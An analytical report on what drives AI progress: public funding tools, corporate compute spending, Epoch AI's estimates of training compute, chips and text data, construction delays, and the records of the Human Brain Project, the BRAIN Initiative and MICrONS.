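Research budgets leave out much of what governments do. The American CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in incentives for building chip factories, many times the yearly federal budget for AI research. It also created a 25% tax credit, which Congress raised to 35% in 2025. But a chip factory takes years to build and may make chips for cars or phones, so nobody can convert the subsidy directly into an amount of AI compute.

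Governments are also customers. The EU plan relies on EuroHPC and 18 member states jointly buying computing time from the gigafactories, since a promised buyer makes it easier for a builder to borrow. While chips are scarce, though, a $46 billion Pentagon order might divert some from companies instead of adding to the total supply.

Loans are even harder to judge from a budget. The Pentagon wants $20 billion for its Office of Strategic Capital, which lends to companies in industries that matter for defence. The money would cover the government's expected cost of making up to $200 billion in loans. The loans are not limited to AI, but they show that a budget line can be smaller than the investment it makes possible. Totals described as "mobilised" usually overstate that investment.

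Speeding up permits costs the government almost nothing. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to approve large data centres faster. If a company has the money and the chips but is waiting for permission to connect to the power grid, a faster permit could add more compute that year than a research programme would. A faster permit doesn't help if the delay comes from a shortage of turbines or transformers.

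Tax rules can involve far larger sums. American companies can now deduct the full cost of new equipment from taxable profit in the year they start using it, whereas the ordinary rules allow a first-year deduction of 20% for computers. If a profitable company installs $100 billion of chips, the full deduction lowers its first-year tax bill by $21 billion at the federal rate of 21%, compared with $4.2 billion under the ordinary rules. The company keeps an extra $16.8 billion in cash that year, about four times the NITRD estimate for 2025. It will pay most of that back through smaller deductions later, so the subsidy is closer to an interest-free loan than a grant. The delay still matters a lot to a company that is spending more than its operations bring in.

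Governments can also restrict inputs, most obviously through export controls, which limit the chips that companies may sell to other countries.

### The move to corporate laboratories

Universities and public laboratories used to build many of the leading AI systems. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) reports that companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. The share of new AI PhDs in North America who went to work in industry rose from 21% in 2004 to about 70% in 2020. According to the same paper, US government agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion to AI in 2021, while companies around the world spent more than $340 billion.

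The count of the largest models ends before ChatGPT's release. According to Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, companies produced nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024, up from about 60% a year earlier. The two counts don't form a single series, because a notable model need not be among the largest, and notability is a matter of judgment. But both show that companies build most of the leading systems.

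The cost of computing is the obvious explanation for the change in large models. OpenAI's reported cloud computing bill for 2025, $16 billion, was almost four times the NITRD estimate of all federal spending on AI research that year. Computing costs explain less of why researchers moved to companies, which also pay higher salaries and have data that universities cannot get, so more grant money would address only part of the gap.

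Where models are built is also a poor guide to where the ideas came from. A model is counted under the company that did the final training, even if a university developed the method and public grants funded the staff's education. The shift in the doctorate figures means that more public spending on education now contributes to work credited to companies.

### Five hours of corporate spending

The four largest corporate spenders plan to spend up to about $740 billion in total in 2026, or roughly $84 million an hour. The BRAIN Initiative, the main US programme for developing tools to study the brain, has a 2026 budget of about $429 million, which the four companies would spend in about five hours. They would spend the equivalent of the entire 2026 federal request for AI research in about 33 hours.

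No plausible increase in the research grants described here would let universities train models as large as those of the leading companies. If progress depends mainly on compute, forecasters can largely ignore those grants and watch company spending, along with the few public plans large enough to matter, such as the Pentagon's.

The spending gap is a much weaker guide to influence, because the two kinds of money buy different things. The companies' money buys buildings and equipment, while a research grant mostly pays people, and anyone can use what they publish. If a university group found a method that let every company do the same work with 1% less compute, and it applied to everything the four companies plan to buy, it would be worth $7.4 billion a year to them, more than the whole federal AI research budget. That figure is an upper limit for a hypothetical case, and it doesn't show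 how often public research produces such methods. But a small budget can have a large effect when many companies copy the result.

*Innovation Lightbulb*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that private capital cannot replace public investment in science, especially basic research. One good reason to believe this is that a company rarely earns much from a discovery its rivals can use for free. The federal government also describes its AI research as complementing industry's. Yet the administration's 2027 request would cut NSF's total budget by 55%, to $4 billion, according to *Applied AI and Quantum Funding Holds Firm in FY2027 Amid Science Cuts* (Griffin, 2026).

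It has become harder to argue that public funding influences AI, because some methods work on small models but fail on large ones, and a university group without large computers cannot find out which. If more of the useful research now needs large-scale experiments, a grant that pays only for people will achieve less than it did in 2010. Public supercomputers could help if AI researchers get enough time on them.

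Any effect of a cut would also be slow to appear. A doctoral student who starts on a grant this year may publish a useful method in 2029 and join a company in 2031. Comparing this year's public budget with this year's models would miss nearly all of the grant's effect, even if that effect were large.

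## Counts of physical inputs: compute, chips and data

Money improves a model only through what it buys, so counts of operations, chips and text ought to predict progress better than budgets do. But companies publish few of these counts, so outsiders estimate most of them. Their estimates of chip numbers start from company accounts, so those accounts can't serve as an independent check on the estimates.

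### Estimating a training run from outside

Most public figures for training compute come from Epoch AI, whose database covers more than 3,700 models. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes what its researchers do when a developer doesn't disclose the number of operations. If they know the size of the network and of its training data, they count the operations directly. A language model processes text in tokens, fragments that average about 0.8 of an English word, and

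training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens processed.

For each training token, the network does roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of six. Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 405 billion × 15 trillion, or 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is close to the figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵ in Epoch AI's list of the largest models.

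Some developers disclose the hardware they used but not the size of the network. Epoch AI then estimates the total computation by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they probably reached, which is typically 30% to 50% in a large run. For example, OpenAI reported that an early image model took about 2,500 chip-days on a chip capable of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At 30% of peak speed, that comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

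When a developer reveals neither, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve relating scores to compute for models whose compute it knows, then uses the curve to find the compute that matches the scores of the developer's model. When Epoch AI tested the method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI doesn't use the method for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, because some of their performance comes from the extra computing at that stage. Any study of whether compute predicts benchmark scores has to leave these estimates out, because the method builds in a relationship between the two.

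Epoch AI labels its training compute estimates by their uncertainty. A "confident" estimate has a 90% probability of being within a factor of 3 of the truth, a "likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31. Its estimates for recent models from the leading companies are mostly at the speculative end. Epoch AI estimates that Claude Opus 4 took 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, largely by reasoning that it was bigger than Anthropic's earlier models. For OpenAI's o3, it judges only that training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

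The problem is worst for the newest models. In its September 2026 summary, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Another year of growth at the usual rate would have raised the record to about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Companies may well have done undisclosed runs of that size, but we can't tell from the public record whether they did or whether growth slowed.

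### Fivefold growth and what paid for it

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval: fourfold to sixfold), according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. At that rate it doubles every five months, and it has grown roughly 10,000-fold in total.

Estimates of how fast training compute has grown depend on which models are counted. In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI found that the compute used to train notable models had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. For language models, it grew 9.5-fold a year from mid-2017, mostly because they started small, and growth slowed to about fivefold a year once they caught up with the largest systems of other kinds around 2020. For the ten largest models of any kind, the best estimate of growth since 2018 was 4.2-fold a year, or 3.3-fold with the inclusion of two Go-playing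 programs that used unusually large amounts of compute for their time.

Epoch AI tested a growth rate of fourfold to fivefold a year by projecting forward from GPT-3, which took 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020. The projection for December 2023, when Google released Gemini Ultra, was 4 × 10²⁵ to 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Epoch AI estimates that Gemini Ultra took 5 × 10²⁵. But the growth rate came partly from models released after GPT-3. A forecaster in 2020 would have had rates from 3.2-fold to 6.9-fold a year to choose from, depending on the set of models, and these imply about 2 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The estimate for Gemini Ultra is inside that range, but the top of the range is about fifteen times the bottom after only three and a half years.

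The growth in compute should equal the growth in spending multiplied by the growth in what a dollar buys. Training costs are rising about 3.5-fold a year, and the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen 49% a year since 2023:

3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2.

This is very close to the fivefold growth Epoch AI finds by counting operations. On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of the growth comes from spending more and one quarter from cheaper computing, so a forecaster can learn most of what there is to know about the size of the largest runs from their budgets.

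The close match is partly luck, because the figures cover different periods. The compute trend starts in 2020, while the price trend covers only 2023 to 2025. Epoch AI reports that performance per dollar rose 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. At the earlier rate, a company that wanted five times the compute a year later had to spend 4.7 times as much money.

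Older figures fit less well. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Multiplying that by an earlier estimate of hardware progress, 1.35-fold a year, gives only 3.2-fold, well below the 4.2-fold annual growth in compute since 2018. One possible reason is that developers moved to less precise arithmetic, which lets a chip do more operations a second. Epoch AI's compute totals include that gain, but its 49% figure adjusts for precision and so excludes it.

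### More chips, faster chips and longer runs

A company can increase training compute by using more chips, using faster ones, or running them for longer. Epoch AI estimated the growth of each since 2018:

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69-fold | about 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53-fold | about 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41-fold | about 27% |

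The shares are based on logarithms because the three factors multiply. The product of the factors is 3.6-fold growth, somewhat less than the 4.2-fold growth that Epoch AI measured directly. The two figures differ because developers disclose different details for different models.

As Nvidia's chips have become faster, they have generally also become more expensive and used more power. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs? (2026)* contrasts them with ordinary processors in the late twentieth century, which became much faster without using more energy or costing more. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but does about 200 times as much work. A dollar therefore buys 37 times as much work, though a company that replaces its chips one for one still needs a much larger budget.

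Epoch AI reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record was about 80,000 H100-equivalents then and is now about 1.5 million, at SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis.

The world's supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than the largest training runs. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further, but Epoch AI cautions that the evidence is not statistically significant and that the slowdown could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. The largest runs can grow faster than the supply for a while if they last longer and use a larger share of the chips.

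These chip counts are estimates based partly on revenue. Nvidia doesn't publish how many chips of each type it sells, so Epoch AI divides the company's revenue among chip types using remarks from Nvidia's earnings calls, then divides each share by an estimated chip price, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains. Any close correlation between spending and chip counts therefore partly reflects how the counts were calculated. Epoch AI then converts each chip into H100-equivalents by its peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, which can be a poor guide to useful work. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists a recent finding that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its peak computing power grew only 2.6-fold.

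A model trained with less compute can also be better than one trained with more. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Until late 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for all later training. New reinforcement learning methods then made later training far more productive. In Epoch AI's illustration, a company could match a model that cost $200 million to pretrain by spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on reinforcement learning.

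OpenAI's total spending on research compute still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so measuring its effort by GPT-5's final training run would wrongly show a decline. Epoch AI expected final runs to start growing again with GPT-6, once companies had scaled up the new methods.

### How much text is left

More compute calls for more data. For a given amount of training compute, a network learns best when it sees about 20 tokens per parameter. Putting this into the formula for training compute gives

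tokens = √(20/6 × training compute),

so five times the compute needs about 2.2 times the text. In practice, the datasets of large language models grew about 2.4-fold a year between 2010 and 2024, when the largest had around 10 trillion tokens. These figures come from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, the main attempt to compare this growth with the amount of text that people have written.

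"Will we run out of data?" estimates that the web pages in Google's index contain 510 trillion tokens of text, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. The estimate assumes about 250 billion pages, about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token, and allows for the uncertainty in each number. Much of that text is junk, and the paper estimates that developers can use 10% to 40% of it without making the model worse. Developers can also train on good text several times, which the paper treats as equivalent to having up to five times as much. The two adjustments nearly cancel, leaving an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens.

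If the trends of the time continued, a single training run would use the whole stock of text between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028, and would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The date would come about a year earlier if companies "overtrained", which means training a smaller network on more text than is ideal for its training budget so that it takes less compute to run.

In 2022 the same group expected high-quality text to run out by 2026, as Fortune (2024) reported. It has since revised that forecast because carefully filtered web pages turned out to be at least as good as books and other curated text, and training on the same text several times did less harm than expected. Both findings amount to software progress. The supply of data depends on what researchers know how to use, so what looks like a physical limit on tokens can rise by a large factor without anyone writing new text.

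As of late 2026, it is too early to judge the newer forecast. If the largest datasets had kept growing 2.4-fold a year, they would now have around 90 trillion tokens, less than a third of the effective stock. Outsiders can't check whether they have grown that fast, because several leading developers no longer disclose the size of their datasets. The largest known training run, Grok 4, used about a hundredth of the compute at which the text would run out. If compute grows fivefold a year, training runs would reach that level a little under three years after Grok 4, which again points to 2028.

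Training on more text also doesn't guarantee a better model. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet testers did not find it markedly better than smaller rival models, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Some suspect that xAI's rivals had better methods.

### Buying and making new data

Paying people to write more text for pretraining would be prohibitively expensive. Villalobos and colleagues give the example of 10 million people each typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day. In a year, they would produce 70 trillion words, about as much text as Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and their wages would come to hundreds of billions of dollars. Private messages and social media posts might hold another two quadrillion tokens, but Villalobos and colleagues estimate that using them would delay the shortage by only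 about a year and a half, even if companies could overcome the privacy and legal problems.

Models can write text far more cheaply than people can. By early 2024 OpenAI's models were producing about 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. But a model that trains repeatedly on model output can lose the rarer features of human writing, so its text becomes increasingly uniform. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall? (2025)* adds that nobody can reliably verify synthetic text on open-ended subjects. Synthetic data works much better in mathematics, programming and games, where a computer can discard the wrong answers. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, for example, learned to solve geometry problems entirely from synthetic data.

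Synthetic data also makes compute harder to count. If a company uses a large model to write the training text for a small one, it isn't obvious whether the small model's training compute should include the compute used by the large one. Leaving it out makes the small model look very efficient.

Reinforcement learning needs a different kind of data. Developers build "environments", each of which combines a task, the software in which a model attempts it and a way to score the result. An environment might be a program with a bug, along with tests that pass only when the bug is gone. Experts also write difficult questions, reference answers and marking schemes. A dollar spent on these tasks buys much more training than a dollar spent on ordinary text, because a model can attempt the same task many times and learn from each attempt. If an expert charged a hypothetical $100 an hour and needed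 ten hours to build and check a task, $1 billion would buy a million tasks. A company might therefore pay for expert work even though it would never pay people to write as much text as the internet contains.

The supply of good tasks may still limit progress. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase the compute for this stage tenfold every four months, and suggests that the time needed to build environments is one reason it doesn't grow even faster. A task also stops being useful once the model solves it every time, so developers have to keep paying for harder ones. Counts of tokens or chips leave out this spending, and company accounts don't separate it from other payments to staff and contractors. Forecasters who track only compute will miss it, although it may explain some of the software progress that seems to have no clear cause.

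### Construction times

Larger amounts of compute take longer to obtain. Epoch AI estimates the delay between planning and use at different scales:

| What the company must do | Investment in compute | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
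| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year to the time it takes to build. The argument for a slowdown is that few investors will pay for a thousandfold increase at once. They pay for one step, wait to see how much the resulting models earn, and then decide on the next, so their decisions come further apart as each step takes longer to build. Epoch AI calculated that OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030 if it kept growing at its 2025 rate of about 2.2-fold a year, but that longer delays would push this back to about 2035.

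The slowdown isn't visible in the spending figures yet. OpenAI planned to triple its compute spending in 2026, and Anthropic's has been growing even faster. Investors evidently haven't waited to see whether each data centre succeeds before paying for the next. Builders can also work faster than usual, as xAI did when it finished the first stage of Colossus in 122 days. Still, Epoch AI currently estimates that a gigawatt data centre takes 2.1 years to build, and chip factories are rarely built quickly. The delays probably matter more for the early 2030s than for the next year or two.

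### The limit on longer runs

Training runs can't keep getting longer, because a company that starts later can use better chips and better methods. Suppose a model must be ready by a fixed date and the company has to choose its chips and methods when the run begins. If progress multiplies what a day of computing can achieve by e^g each year, a run of L years achieves an amount proportional to

L × e^(−gL),

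which is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that software improves threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold. Then g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.4, and the best length is about 0.72 years, or 8.6 months. Frontier runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020 and would reach this limit around May 2027, although the 90% interval stretches from August 2025 to September 2029.

If training runs then stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. Companies could make up the difference by using more chips, including chips at several sites, but that would cost more.

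The date when frontier training runs reach their longest sensible length depends heavily on the rate of software progress. At the tenfold rate that Epoch AI's later essay gives as its best estimate, the longest sensible run is 4.6 months, and frontier runs would have reached that length in about mid-2025. In that case, the contribution from longer runs may already be over.

### When labs outgrow the supply

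The leading labs can outgrow the chip industry only until they use most of its chips. In Epoch AI's example of two labs that start with 20% of the world's compute, the labs quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples, so their share rises as follows:

20% → 27% → 36% → 47% → 63% → 84%.

The two labs would pass 80% of the world's AI compute just before the end of the fifth year, and within another year they would need more chips than exist. The starting point is realistic, since OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15% to 20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. The assumed growth rate for the world may be too high. If the total stock grew only 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent chip sales, the two labs would reach 80% in about three years.

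The industry would have to multiply its spending by about 2.7 every year to keep quadrupling the labs' compute after that, with chips that improve 49% a year. AI capital expenditure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output, so two years of that growth would take it to around 7%. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

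If the industry's spending stopped growing, its total compute would still grow for several years, though more slowly, because companies would add new chips faster than they retired old ones, and the new chips would be better.

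## Records of large brain-research programmes

Since 2013, three large publicly funded programmes have supported brain research. The European Union's Human Brain Project set out to simulate the brain. The American BRAIN Initiative develops tools for studying it, and MICrONS, also American, mapped a piece of mouse brain. All three have run long enough for their results to be compared with their founders' promises. There is no public sign that the leading AI companies rely on a method from any of them, but only MICrONS made better machine learning a central aim.

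### The plan to simulate a human brain

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, told a TED audience in 2009 that scientists could build a human brain in a computer within ten years. He already led the Blue Brain Project, which was simulating a small piece of rat cortex, the outer layer of the brain, one neuron at a time. His bottom-up approach was to measure the shapes, electrical properties and connections of individual cells, write equations for each cell, and run them all together on a supercomputer. If the details were right, the behaviour of the whole brain should emerge without anyone needing a theory of thought first.

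In 2013 the EU chose Markram's Human Brain Project as one of its first two "flagships", with a budget of €1 billion, according to Research Professional News' *The successes and setbacks of the Human Brain Project*. The grant proposal was more cautious than Markram's TED talk. Its aim was to build a computing infrastructure for brain research and "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain", as quoted in *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024). The simulations were to start with the mouse brain and progress to the human brain.

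Many neuroscientists thought this was premature. They didn't know how most neurons connect, or which details of a cell matter for what the brain does. A simulation with millions of unknown values can reproduce the available measurements and still be wrong about what hasn't been measured. Even an accurate simulation might be as hard to understand as a real brain. In 2014 the neuroscientists Yves Frégnac and Gilles Laurent complained in *Nature* that the project was turning into an expensive exercise in information technology with too little neuroscience.

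In July 2014 several hundred scientists signed an open letter asking the European Commission for an evaluation of the Human Brain Project's science and management and for an independent steering committee. One immediate cause was a plan to move much of the research on cognition out of the project's core. The project's board started a mediation that September, and a committee of 27 reported the following March. It recommended that the project run fewer activities, set concrete goals it could reach in the time available, and bring back cognitive and systems neuroscience. It also told the project to describe its mission "clearly and faithfully", which suggests that the committee thought the public had been promised too much.

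Markram and the other two members of the executive lost control of the Human Brain Project in 2015, and Katrin Amunts, who maps the anatomy of the human brain, became its scientific director in 2016. The project then moved away from a single giant simulation towards shared data, software and models at several levels of detail.

The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023 after receiving €607 million, which Pipa and colleagues count as EU funding. The original €1 billion was supposed to include money from national governments and the project's partners, so the 39% gap between the two figures isn't an exact measure of the shortfall.

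### What the project achieved

Pipa and colleagues, a panel of five experts, assessed the Human Brain Project for the European Commission, which had funded it. Their overall verdict was very favourable. The project produced over 3,000 publications, a three-dimensional atlas with more than 200 maps of brain areas, and EBRAINS, an online platform where researchers share data and run simulations. EBRAINS had about 8,500 users by September 2023.

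The work on epilepsy impressed the panel most. When drugs do not help a patient, surgeons may remove the tissue where seizures start, but that tissue can be hard to find. Researchers use the patient's brain scans to build a network of connected regions and give each region equations that can produce seizures. They adjust the equations until the simulated seizures match recordings from electrodes in the patient's brain. The fitted model indicates where the seizures begin. A trial in 13 French hospitals, with an expected 356 patients, was testing whether using these models improves surgery, but it had no results when the panel finished writing in July 2024.

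None of this work produced a simulated human brain. The epilepsy models treat a whole region as one unit, which takes far less computing than simulating its cells. Pipa and colleagues write that the project's whole-brain models can't yet represent functions such as cognition, and that large models at the level of cells need more computing than most researchers can get. Supercomputers typically take several minutes to simulate one second of activity in a large, detailed network. At five minutes per simulated second, one day of learning would take 300 days to simulate.

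The critics were therefore right about the original target. The panel's praise does not contradict this, because the panel judged the project mainly as a builder of infrastructure, which it became after the mediation. The project's own indicators also emphasise infrastructure. It exceeded its targets on 9 of 15, especially those that counted institutions using EBRAINS or contributing to it, but a project can do well on such measures without anyone understanding the brain better.

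The chapters of the assessment are also less favourable than its summary. They report little use of a platform for sharing clinical data, "no major breakthroughs" from the early research on cognition, and no successful overall strategy for the robotics work. None of these findings appears in the summary or in the European Commission's *Human Brain Project 10 years assessment* (2024), a web page that repeats parts of it.

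### What it did for AI

The contrast is particularly sharp for AI. The Commission's page lists "remarkable advances" in brain-inspired computing, robotics and AI. But the original proposal didn't mention AI, and the panel, in its chapter on AI, calls the work "quite fragmented", with little direct impact on the applications the proposal envisaged. Researchers from different fields found it hard to work together, so they split into small groups that ran separate experiments. By 2024 few of their results had been added to EBRAINS or tested in realistic conditions. The panel had a higher opinion of the project's neuromorphic machines.

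The project did produce new learning methods, including e-prop, which the panel singles out. The standard method for training an ordinary network on a sequence, such as speech, stores everything the network did and then works backwards through time to find which connections caused an error. Real neurons almost certainly can't do this. In e-prop, each connection keeps a running trace of its recent activity. When an error signal arrives, the connection combines it with the trace and adjusts itself at once. The resulting adjustments approximate those of the standard method.

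Another method, BrainProp, uses feedback modelled on attention to decide which connections should change. Both methods address the serious scientific question of how a brain could learn as well as an artificial network does. A good answer may not help AI companies, since their chips can already run the standard method. It is most likely to be useful where memory or power is very limited.

Pipa and colleagues note that industrial AI, which ran mostly on graphics chips, grew rapidly during the project, and that the project's focus shifted towards AI in response. If brain research had been driving AI progress, the project should have influenced industrial AI more than industrial AI influenced the project.

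### The BRAIN Initiative

President Obama announced the BRAIN Initiative (Brain Research Through Advancing Innovative Neurotechnologies) in 2013. As its name suggests, the programme has mostly funded better ways to record, map and stimulate the brain. This is less risky than funding a brain simulation, because a good recording method is useful even if the theory behind the first experiment turns out to be wrong. Ten institutes and centres of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) fund and manage the main part of the programme.

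NIH's share grew from $46 million in 2014 to $560 million in 2021. Since 2017 it has come from two sources: the ordinary budgets of the ten institutes, known as base funding, and the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 law that fixed a different extra amount for each year up to 2026. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget* and, for 2026, from SfN's *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill*, a letter from the Society for Neuroscience to its members:

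| Fiscal year | Base funding | Cures Act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 468 | 152 | 620 |
| 2023 | 230 | 450 | 680 |
| 2024 | 230 | 172 | 402 |
| 2025 | 230 | 91 | 321 |
| 2026 | 234 | 195 | 429 |
| 2027, if base funding stays flat | 234 | 0 | 234 |

When the programme's Cures Act money rose by $298 million in 2023, its peak year, Congress halved its base funding. The Cures Act money then fell, as the law had scheduled, but Congress did not restore the base, so the programme's budget fell by 41% in 2024 and another 20% in 2025.

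The recovery in 2026 was mostly automatic too. The budget rose by $108 million, about a third, and $104 million of the increase was already scheduled in the Cures Act.

Budgets also became a worse guide to the amount of research. NIH used to pay for most grants one year at a time, but it now pays for more of them entirely in advance. If a four-year grant costs $2 million, paying in advance takes $2 million from this year's budget instead of $500,000, so the same budget starts a quarter as many grants. Paying in advance contributed to a 37% fall in the number of new neuroscience grants in 2025, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience, BRAIN Initiative gain budget in ‘bad’ NIH funding bill* (2026). The 2026 law lets NIH continue funding grants in advance at the 2025 level.

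Congress has not yet decided the budget for 2027. The Cures Act money has run out, so the programme would shrink by 45%, to about a third of its 2023 peak, if base funding stays flat. A group of 150 organizations has asked for $468 million, according to The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative*. The House committee's bill rejects the President's proposal to cut NIH by more than 10%, as COSSA's *FY 2027 House LHHS Appropriations Analysis* (2026) reports, and would raise NIH's total by $100 million. The bill contains no direct Cures Act funding, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' summary, *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education, and Related Agencies*. The BRAIN Initiative's budget therefore depends on how much Congress adds to the base funding of the ten institutes.

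The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own health bill on 16 November. Congress had passed none of the regular spending bills when the fiscal year began in October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). A stopgap law keeps at least some programmes running until 11 December, mostly at 2026 funding levels.

The initiative's supporters defend it almost entirely on medical and scientific grounds. One of its successes is adaptive deep brain stimulation, in which an implant monitors brain activity and adjusts its electrical pulses in response, for example to relieve the symptoms of Parkinson's disease. *From Discovery to Hope* (Montojo, 2026) describes a small pilot study that used a similar approach for severe post-traumatic stress disorder. It is a friendly account, since Montojo has worked with the initiative as a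 private funder for more than a decade, but even so, the benefits it describes are treatments and knowledge about memory and emotion. It would be unfair to call the initiative a failure for not improving language models, but forecasters also shouldn't count its $429 million as spending on AI.

### MICrONS and the cubic millimetre

MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks) is the best test of the three, because its sponsor wanted better algorithms. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started it in 2016 as part of the BRAIN effort and spent about $100 million on it. People and animals can learn to recognize a new object from very few examples, while the artificial networks of the time needed thousands. IARPA hoped that a detailed map of cortex would show how the brain does this, and that engineers could then copy the method.

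The largest team measured both the activity and the wiring of neurons in the same piece of tissue. Scientists at Baylor College of Medicine showed videos to a mouse and recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in its visual cortex. The Allen Institute in Seattle then cut a cubic millimetre of that cortex into more than 25,000 slices and photographed them with electron microscopes. Researchers at Princeton used machine learning to trace each cell from slice to slice. The map has more than 200,000 cells and about 500 million synapses, and for many neurons it shows both what they respond to and what they connect to.

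The main results appeared in *Nature* and its sister journals in April 2025. One was that neurons with similar responses are more likely to connect, even across areas of the visual cortex. Another was that inhibitory neurons, which reduce other cells' activity, connect more selectively than many scientists had assumed. These are major findings about the brain, and the map will be useful to neuroscientists for many years.

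The programme had much less effect on machine learning. Its most direct attempt, published in 2019, used recordings of how mouse neurons respond to thousands of pictures. For each pair of pictures, the researchers measured how similar the two patterns of brain activity were. They then trained an image classifier both to name the pictures correctly and to respond similarly to pictures that produced similar activity in the mouse's brain. The classifier was more accurate on noisy and deliberately distorted pictures than one with ordinary training. This shows that brain data can improve an artificial network, at least a small one on a simple task. But the work didn't need the wiring map, which was the expensive part of the programme.

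The map came too late to guide the programme's algorithms. Researchers first released it in 2021 and were still correcting it years later. By then engineers had found another way to make networks learn from a few examples, by training very large language models on huge amounts of text. AI has helped neuroscience more than the reverse. Researchers needed machine learning to trace so many cells, and a separate neural network trained on the mouse recordings can predict how the neurons will respond to new videos.

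AI companies disclose little about their methods, so some influence from brain mapping could be hidden. But a company that had found a valuable technique in the mouse cortex would have good reason to fund more such maps, and no leading AI company is known to fund them on a scale that would suggest it has found one.

### How much a programme's history can prove

These histories are good evidence against specific promises. Markram gave a date, the EU provided several hundred million euros, and no simulated human brain exists. His defenders can reply that the project got less money than planned and changed direction early. This might explain a delay, but critics pointed out in 2014 that knowledge about how neurons connect was missing, and the other €400 million would not obviously have produced it.

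They are much weaker evidence about whether brain research helps AI in general, partly because there are so few of them. Suppose that each large brain programme has a probability p of producing an important AI method within about ten years, and that the programmes are independent. The probability that none of three does so is

(1 − p)³.

If each programme independently had a 10% chance of success, the chance that all three would fail would be 73%. If each had a 50% chance, it would be 12.5%. The record is therefore evidence against the idea that such programmes usually succeed, but it can't distinguish a small chance of success from none. The evidence is weaker still because the BRAIN Initiative hardly tried to improve AI. If only MICrONS counts as a real attempt, the record is a single failure, which is weak evidence even against a 50% chance of success.

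Even a small chance of success might justify the money, because a 1% saving in compute could be worth a lot to the largest companies. So a government could reasonably fund another such programme even if a forecaster could reasonably ignore it.

Nobody knows what would have happened without the programmes, either. Europe might have spent the €607 million on roads, or divided it among hundreds of separate laboratories, one of which might have found something better. Many of the atlases and recording tools would probably have appeared anyway, but later. The programmes also trained people, some of whom later went to work in AI, and an assessment of published methods would not measure that contribution.

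Benefits can also take decades to arrive. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to an edge in one place, and others that respond to the same edge anywhere in a wider area. Kunihiko Fukushima built a similar arrangement into an artificial network in 1980, and later versions, known as convolutional networks, became the dominant method for image recognition after 2012. In 1970, an evaluator of Hubel and Wiesel's grants would have found no benefit to AI.

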